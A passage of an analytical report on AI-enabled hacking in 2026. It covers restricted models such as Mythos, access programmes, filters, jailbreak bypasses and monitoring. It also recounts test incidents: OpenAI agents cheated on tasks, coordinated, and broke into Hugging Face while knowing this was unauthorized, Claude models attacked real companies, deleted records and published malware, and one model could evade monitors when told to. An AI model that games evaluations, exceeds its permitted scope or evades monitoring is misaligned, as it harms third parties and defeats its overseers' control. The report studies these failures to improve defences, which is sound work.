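Some security specialists think AI mainly speeds up attacks that defenders already know, while others think it has removed the need for skill. Anthropic makes both arguments in its September report. It writes that "the attacks themselves are familiar" and exploit weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, but that attackers no longer need to be skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks.

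Dekel and Fakterman's finding that agents used standard tools supports the first view, as does GMO's failure to fix known weaknesses. Casovan concludes that the fundamentals of security are the same, but that AI has made neglecting them more dangerous.

But a familiar kind of attack can exploit a flaw that the manufacturer does not know about, which leaves customers with no patch to install. Anthropic describes a group in China, including two undergraduates, whose AI system identified more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in network equipment in one month. In the PHP case, Calif's researchers worked with AI to turn a problem that had been unresolved for two years into a working exploit. They were specialists, so their success shows that AI can extend what experts can do, but not that it can turn beginners into experts.

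The best example for the skill argument is a lone French-speaking activist who, according to Anthropic, attacked 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14. The activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen AI keys and built a search engine that exposed people associated with a political movement. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that for decades a sophisticated operation suggested to investigators that a government was behind it, but Anthropic no longer considers that a reliable sign.

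Guru and colleagues offer some statistical support, having found only a weak correlation (0.28, where 1 is a perfect match) between a user's technical skill and the other parts of the risk score. They also saw more users of low and moderate skill attempting live operations in the second half of their study. Neither finding shows that unskilled users succeed as often as skilled ones, because the score does not measure success.

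The attackers in Anthropic's examples were not beginners either. One of the Chinese students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. ShinyHunters was a well-known criminal collective, and GTG-20006 appears to have been state-backed. The activist's previous experience is unclear, but designing custom tools and coordinating several AI agents, as the activist did, takes some ability. To show that the skill barrier has gone, researchers would need to find people with no hacking background who now break into well-defended organisations, and compare their success rate with that of similar people before these models existed.

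The evidence is stronger that AI replaces labour than that it replaces expertise. A capable person can now do what used to take a team, and can attack many organisations at once. More autonomy does not always mean more harm, and Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. But cheaper attacks make smaller targets worth pursuing, which most threatens organisations that attackers used to ignore because breaking in would have cost more than it was worth.

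## Claude Mythos and restricted access to models that can hack

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, five months before it described attackers using models that anyone could buy. Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic thought its existing safeguards were too weak for a public release. It instead gave the model to selected defenders so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

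Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says the company also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It attributes the model's hacking ability to its general strength in programming and reasoning. If that is right, labs can't easily make a model much better at programming without also making it better at hacking.

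Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the June expansion. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but has safeguards that take effect when a user asks for help with hacking. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to Glasswing members.

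Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both models, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic built a new filter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

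### How large a jump Mythos was

Anthropic says it used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers have fixed both. Outsiders can verify these examples, but Anthropic chose them. For many of the other flaws, it published only a cryptographic fingerprint, so that it could later prove what it had found without helping attackers.

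Anthropic also reported results on CyberGym, a test in which a model reads a description of a known software flaw and has to write something that makes the software crash. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* lists scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. Anthropic later revised the Opus score to 74%, which cut the lead from about 17 percentage points to about 9.

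AISI's tests provide better evidence because AISI designed and ran them itself. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which require a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. In the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more might do better. But the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, which a real attacker would have to avoid.

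AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also became the first model to complete a second simulation, based on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released soon afterwards, seemed just as good. It scored slightly higher on the expert puzzles, 71.4% to 68.6%, according to AISI figures in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains much of the disagreement in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing members received a much stronger one. The best models also scored so close to the maximum on several tests that the results barely distinguished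 them.

Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from large gains on four of the benchmarks, one of them Anthropic's own. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, and many identify the flaw for the model. The index is therefore weak evidence of how well Mythos Preview finds flaws.

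Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded. In April the total was 142% above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above. The rise coincided with Glasswing, but spending on the search for flaws also increased greatly at the same time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

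Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them is unclear. It seems to raise fewer false alarms, partly because it can write an exploit to check whether a flaw is real. This saves reviewers' time, which is often the scarcest resource.

### Where newer models stand

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of its safety policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test using 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that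 test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with limits on its cyber abilities.

Anthropic's latest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, scores 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, which measures how often a model completes an attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, scores 67.6% with its safeguards off. The tasks may have changed since April, so the scores may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that the public can now buy a model with more underlying hacking ability than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld. The safeguards on Opus 5.5 keep attackers from using that ability.

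Anthropic has proposed a voluntary security and evaluation standard for frontier developers and says regulation should eventually make such rules binding on all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI already use most of the measures that a standard for deployed models would cover. Such a standard would need to specify how well each measure must work and how outsiders could check this.

### Staged release

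In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and adds users as its safeguards improve. While the group is small, attackers can't simply sign up for the model, and defenders have time to fix the vulnerabilities it finds. OpenAI did this with Astra, giving its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers before other defenders.

Honest users outside the group have to wait, including the security staff of most hospitals and water companies and people who want the model for work unrelated to hacking.

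The benefit of delaying a model's general release is better measured by the number of flaws defenders have fixed than by the number they have found, because attackers can still exploit a flaw until it is fixed. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what Glasswing had fixed and learned. A standard could require such reports from every developer.

It could also specify what ends the waiting period. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released the model publicly less than three months after calling all existing safeguards insufficient. The safeguards may well have improved enough in that time, since Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on this problem in the month before launch. But the company both set the test and decided that it had passed. Anthropic has since promised the US government earlier access to its models and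 their safeguards, which would give officials a chance to disagree before a release.

### Verified users

Some legitimate jobs, such as penetration testing, require a model that will attack computer systems, so both labs remove some safeguards for users whose identity and work they have checked.

Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and individuals can apply with government photo ID. Red Team Access allows up to 75 people in an organisation to carry out authorised attacks and develop exploits. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids. It is limited to 25 people, and Anthropic reviews applications with the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes a similar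 division at OpenAI, between Daybreak Blue for defence and Daybreak Red for work that includes attack.

Verification keeps out anonymous attackers and gives investigators a name if something goes wrong. It does much less against a dishonest employee of an approved firm or a thief with an approved user's credentials. Anthropic's rules partly address theft by requiring Defense Access users to replace their AI keys at least every seven days and barring them from using long-lived keys from 15 December 2026. One of the extortion groups in Anthropic's September report used a stolen key for about three weeks, which a seven-day limit would have made harder.

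The restrictions burden small security firms most. To qualify for Red Team Access, a firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. Anthropic aims to answer those applications within two weeks but is running late. Approval covers only the firm's own systems, so the firm must apply again for client work. Approved users still run into some refusals.

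Anthropic checks identities and professional records, but applicants mostly just declare that they have the required security. An auditor could inspect a sample of approved organisations, or submit false applications and count how many succeed. Published totals of approvals, rejections and expulsions would also help.

Anthropic can also reach defenders it has vetted less closely. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a list of flaws or suggested repairs. The customer can't ask the model for an exploit. This seems a good fit for a company that only wants its software fixed.

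### Filters on requests

The public versions of these models rely mainly on filters. SC Media reported that Fable 5's filters work in two stages. One system looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity, and a second makes the final decision on anything the first flags.

Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that its filter will still stop a dangerous request it slightly misjudges. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A user who finds a narrow way past the filter will then usually get answers only to the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic worries most about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

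The filters worked completely in tests where no one tried to evade them. Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time on a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, while Fable 5 scored zero, according to Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*. But real attackers will try to evade the filters. Anthropic says outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in a short first test.

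OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the previous model. The company's other filters have to catch the remaining requests, about one in 12, and attackers can make repeated attempts.

Filters make the models less useful to honest users, including defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that frontier models often refused requests from many defenders. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks could interrupt work with no obvious link to security. When its monitoring stops a task that a customer's software is running through OpenAI's API, no user can review the decision and continue.

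Outsiders can test filters more easily than the other safeguards because they can attack filters directly, but it is harder to agree on what a successful attack means. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's technique got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and demonstrate an exploit for one. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. The company regards the bypass as minor, but the government had found the report of it serious enough to justify an order that took two products offline for more than two weeks.

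Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score each technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score close to zero for added ability. A shared scale would have let both sides argue in more precise terms, though it would not have made the government agree.

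The new filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more programming requests that are harmless. A standard that measured only blocked attacks would push developers towards ever broader filters, so standards should also require developers to report the harmless requests they block.

### Routing to a weaker model

When Fable 5's filters flagged a request, Anthropic passed it to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. This is better for honest users than a refusal because they still get an answer, though a worse one. In Anthropic's early data, it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes many people who never work on security, and those who do will have seen it far more often.

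Routing sends suspicious requests to a weaker model instead of the strongest one, but the weaker model also has some hacking ability. Opus 4.8 scored 16.6% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 36.7% for Mythos 5, and it was one of the models that could reproduce the Amazon demonstration. The weaker model therefore needs its own filters, and a developer has to reconsider the routing each time it replaces that model with a better one.

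Anthropic ran the tests behind Fable 5's zero scores in a mode that blocked flagged requests outright. An ordinary user would have received an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, so the scores don't measure this safeguard. An independent tester should score the whole service as customers use it. The tester can also count how often Anthropic switches models, because Anthropic tells users when it does.

### Account monitoring

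Developers can use monitoring to catch attacks spread over many requests, such as GTG-1002's, and then restrict or ban the accounts behind them. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default to allow this monitoring. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers risky.

Customers give up some confidentiality. A bank that sends its code to Mythos for checking may be giving Anthropic a list of the bank's weaknesses. Anthropic says it logs each time its staff look at the data and doesn't train models on it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the 30-day retention period matches a period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, which may make customers wonder who else could see their data. Anthropic plans to let companies keep the records on their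 own systems while its automated checks run on them.

Monitoring is the hardest of these safeguards for outsiders to judge. A developer can publish the number of accounts it has banned, but nobody knows how many attackers it missed. An authorised team could run a simulated campaign across several accounts and measure how long the developer takes to notice. Anthropic took up to two weeks to detect GTG-1002, which provides a baseline to improve on.

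OpenAI also monitors Astra for harmful actions that no user requested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade similar monitors when testers instructed it to, though the company has seen little sign of the model doing this unprompted. Still, a standard that relied on reading a model's written reasoning would depend on a method that became less reliable from one OpenAI model to the next.

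### Who gets access

The argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time. Glasswing's members used that time to find thousands of serious flaws. A repair to an operating system protects everyone who installs it, which is a reasonable argument for starting with very large companies. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people.

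But finding flaws helps only if somebody fixes them. CyberScoop reported a bottleneck in patching and a warning from three security organisations that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term. It also reported that Claude Security, then running on the publicly available Opus 4.8, had helped to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Much useful repair work evidently does not need a restricted model. Many organisations would probably benefit more from extra staff to test and install patches than from access to Mythos. Anthropic's later $35 million fund for open-source security partly addresses this need, but it pays in credits for using Claude.

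Critics also object to AI companies choosing who gets a head start. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, described the original programme as limited to a few major technology companies. Two launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, compete with security firms that were not invited.

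OpenAI took a more open approach from the start. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan to verify users more widely with Anthropic's list of about 40 organisations. Anthropic's October programme is much closer to OpenAI's. It has a level open to individuals, and applicants can now see from the published criteria what they have to prove, which answers much of the complaint about favouritism. But Anthropic can still withdraw access at its sole discretion. A standard could give users the right to be told why and to appeal.

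A more basic objection is that an access list only limits who can get a model from the company that made it. It can't stop a rival from releasing a similar model, and it does nothing about stolen weights or break-ins during testing.

### A window of months

On 22 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, the heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).

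CyberScoop interpreted this to mean that advanced hacking abilities would become broadly available within the year, despite the companies' restrictions. The agencies' wording is vaguer, and they cited no classified evidence, but CyberScoop's reading is plausible. If the lag of 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open-weight models in 2025 held, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027, and no access list would limit who could use it.

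The agencies advised leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, replace unsupported equipment, limit access to critical systems and rehearse their response to a break-in. They acknowledged that none of this was new. They also urged organisations to use AI to defend themselves.

On 27 August more than 100 companies published an open letter with a similar message. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services and Microsoft among the signatories. The companies wrote, "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," and said that attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months. In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, they ask every organisation to treat the problem as urgently as a live incident, and governments to pay for the defence of essential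 services that can't afford it.

Many of the signatories sell the AI and security products that they want others to adopt, but government agencies with nothing to sell had given much the same warning two months earlier. The letter is weaker on what AI companies should do. The signatories ask them for funding, training, responsible access to models and better monitoring of agents, but set no amounts or deadlines. Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, points out that the letter followed a series of cases in which AI models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations. The signatories ask AI companies to invest in authorised testing, but not to isolate their tests better or protect their model weights.

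## Security tests in which models broke into real companies

Testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards reduced is safe only if the model can't reach real systems. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet during tests and broke into several real organisations, which neither company had intended.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and on a research model that it never meant to release. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. It relied instead on isolation, which was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another.

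The isolation failed to stop the agents from communicating with each other or attacking an outside company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research.

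The agents were trying to cheat. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to produce the hidden text without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its version of the scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

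According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one computing cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials and a limited amount of private data. They went from a foothold on one worker to high-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets that its users download.

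### How the accounts fit together

Hugging Face went public first, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that AI agents had carried out from end to end, but the company did not know whose model the agents used. The next day OpenAI contacted the company, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

On 19 July, OpenAI started shutting down the tests after an alert about unusual activity on its research network. Its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they warned Hugging Face on 20 July, it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. The two companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

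OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true, but it makes the detection sound better than it was, because the alert concerned what agents were doing on OpenAI's own network, almost a week after the intrusion at Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's detection was better, though not as good as its first account suggested. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the company had alerts during the attack but rated them too low, so nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face did contain the intrusion, but Wijk and colleagues found that the attack had eased by the morning of 12 July for other reasons: many of the agents' runs had ended, and the agents were learning little about the scorer.

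OpenAI's August account showed that the company had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded a shared internal service, responders found that the agents had administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

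ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported alleged weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in July, and the August account partly supports this. Staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, but its responders had identified a message board eight days earlier. The company accepts that some of these signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Better technology would have helped, and so would sharing what staff already knew.

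Outsiders could check only part of this. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, read about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI, and took no payment. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the events in May. There was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they warn that they could not rule out deception by it. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did and wrote. The account of the missed warnings relies on OpenAI's word, but a company has little reason to invent such failures.

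### The responders' choice of model

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the real attack commands and malicious code in the logs triggered their filters.

The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so none of the stolen credentials in the logs left its systems. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

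The attacking agents' filters had been turned off for a test, but the victim's investigators had to use models with filters on. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised other organisations to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. That is good advice for companies whose business is running AI models, but a hospital or a small manufacturer probably lacks the hardware and staff to follow it.

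Verified access to a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Defense Access, is more realistic for them. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own programme after the attack. But the Hugging Face intrusion was over in a few days, so approval has to come before an attack or within hours of one. A standard could require labs to offer emergency approval and deployers that run essential services to register in advance.

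### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. Irregular, an outside company that builds tests for AI developers, had supplied the test environments for all three. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July.

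Claude was told in these tests that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Anthropic's tests were therefore never isolated from the internet, unlike OpenAI's, where the isolation failed under attack.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic reported in a fuller assessment in September that the model also deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. The software stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors checking new software for threats. Mythos 5 then got into the live database of one of them. In the remaining case,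 an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

In another incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's automated search in July overlooked the set of transcripts that included this incident, and the company found them in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

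The victims did not know about the breaches for a long time, at least six months in the January case. The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic reported in July dated from April, and neither of the two organisations it reached in July had noticed anything. In these incidents, Claude had used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords. Better security at the victims would have helped, but they had no reason to expect an attack from a safety test. The people running the tests were better placed to notice, since each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

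### The UK AI Security Institute, Meta and Google

In the test where Mythos 5 targeted software developers, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations across 10 of 122 runs. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that the attempts were unsuccessful.

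AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, much faster than either lab managed. But the activity had started on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public disclosure, when AISI still had no real-time monitoring.

Meta and Google have also confirmed such cases. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

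### Operational failure or misaligned behaviour

Anthropic at first attributed its incidents mainly to operational problems. In July it argued that Claude had been told everything was simulated, and so reasonably treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic contrasted this with OpenAI's case, in which the models had broken out of their isolation.

By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, in which the models had behaved in ways their developer did not want. In September the company said that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the models had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

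Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 support the change of mind. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the evidence it had seen during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In about 1% of its steps during the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly stated that the systems were real.

The researchers then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, this time with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. If a false belief that the internet was simulated had been driving the behaviour, weakening that belief should have made more difference. The model abandoned its original route when it received a message saying outright that it had reached a live machine on the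 public internet, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The operational explanation fits Opus 4.7 better. It identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it almost never questioned that assumption on its own. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

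In July, Anthropic felt "cautious optimism" because the research model had chosen to stop. That optimism now looks premature, because the model continued the attack in most of the replays.

Confusion explains even less of what OpenAI's agents did. Their instructions allowed them to use only one particular flaw in one target. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined in. One of them reasoned, "This is arguably unauthorized." A few declined to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

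Training may have encouraged this. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks as training went on. Some earned rewards by doing so.

There is also solid evidence that poor operational precautions played a part. In OpenAI's later tests, using the software and instructions from its public products cut the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. Both suggest that ordinary precautions could have prevented the harm, but neither explains why the models attacked systems outside their task. Poor precautions and the models' own behavior could both have contributed. Whatever the balance between them, a security team should assume that a model under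 test may attack anything it can reach.

Anthropic itself did nearly all of the analysis of Claude, and AI graders did much of the classifying. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

### What the companies promised

Anthropic now says test environments need the same standard of security as any other system its models run in. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default and verify this before each evaluation. Testers should also check that each challenge is solvable, because agents given an impossible task tend to look elsewhere for a solution. They should state the limits of the exercise as instructions to the model, and monitor it as it works so they can end any run that crosses those limits.

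The instructions alone will not be enough. When Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 to stay within its task, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% if the reminder came three steps earlier.

OpenAI is putting high-risk tests behind two independent layers of network isolation. It also requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. After a severe alert, staff should pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. That rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June. OpenAI also paused some training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold.

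OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve those monitors. In an equivalent test, Anthropic found that monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. A standard that requires monitoring should therefore cover what the model does as well as what it writes.

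Outside investigation has improved since the brief inquiry at OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to examine which training caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets employees share confidential information.

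The promises about notifying victims are vaguer. OpenAI aims to alert its own staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, but promises only to clarify who decides about notifying affected outsiders. Anthropic promises clear criteria for what it publishes about its models' behaviour and when. Neither promise sets a deadline for notifying victims. Anthropic took three days to notify organisations after finding its first three incidents, which suggests a limit of a few days is workable.

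### Which existing rules would have helped

Most of the failures have a familiar remedy.

| What went wrong | Existing security practice | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's isolation failed | Separate networks, minimal permissions and several independent barriers | Would have made the escape much harder, though the agents also used flaws nobody knew about |
| OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July | Keep an affected system offline until someone understands the whole incident | Would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face |
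| Anthropic and Irregular left the internet connection open | Block outgoing traffic by default, and check a supplier's set-up before using it | Would have prevented all four incidents |
| AISI did not tell its agents what was off limits | Written limits on targets and methods, as in human penetration testing | Might have reduced the activity, but models do not reliably keep to such limits |
| Hugging Face did not connect its alerts | Rate alerts by severity and investigate related ones together | Would have shortened the intrusion |
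| Anthropic's victims did not know for months | Regular review of test logs, and a deadline for notifying victims | Would have reduced the delay but not prevented the break-ins |

The table supports the EFF's case for longstanding security practices. OpenAI's report says that minimal permissions, separation of systems and strong authentication are as vital as ever. Anthropic's incidents were the easiest to prevent, because someone only had to check whether a connection was open.

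OpenAI's case is less simple because its agents found previously unknown flaws and shared what they learned across hundreds of runs. One mistake anywhere in the environment could therefore help all of them. Defenders have always wanted several independent barriers, but many organisations tolerate a weak one because a human intruder might never find it. Relying on that is unwise when tens of thousands of agents are running at once, as they were in July.

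Conventional security rules also barely address some of the causes. They do not require testers to remove impossible tasks, check whether training has rewarded cheating, or plan for a monitor that accepts the model's excuses. A standard for AI test environments would need to add these requirements to the conventional ones and apply them to labs, outside testers such as Irregular, and public bodies such as AISI.

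## What has been taken from AI companies

In the past few years, outsiders and employees have taken, or tried to take, business records, confidential designs, access to a restricted model and hundreds of millions of model outputs from AI companies. None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier lab's unreleased weights.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

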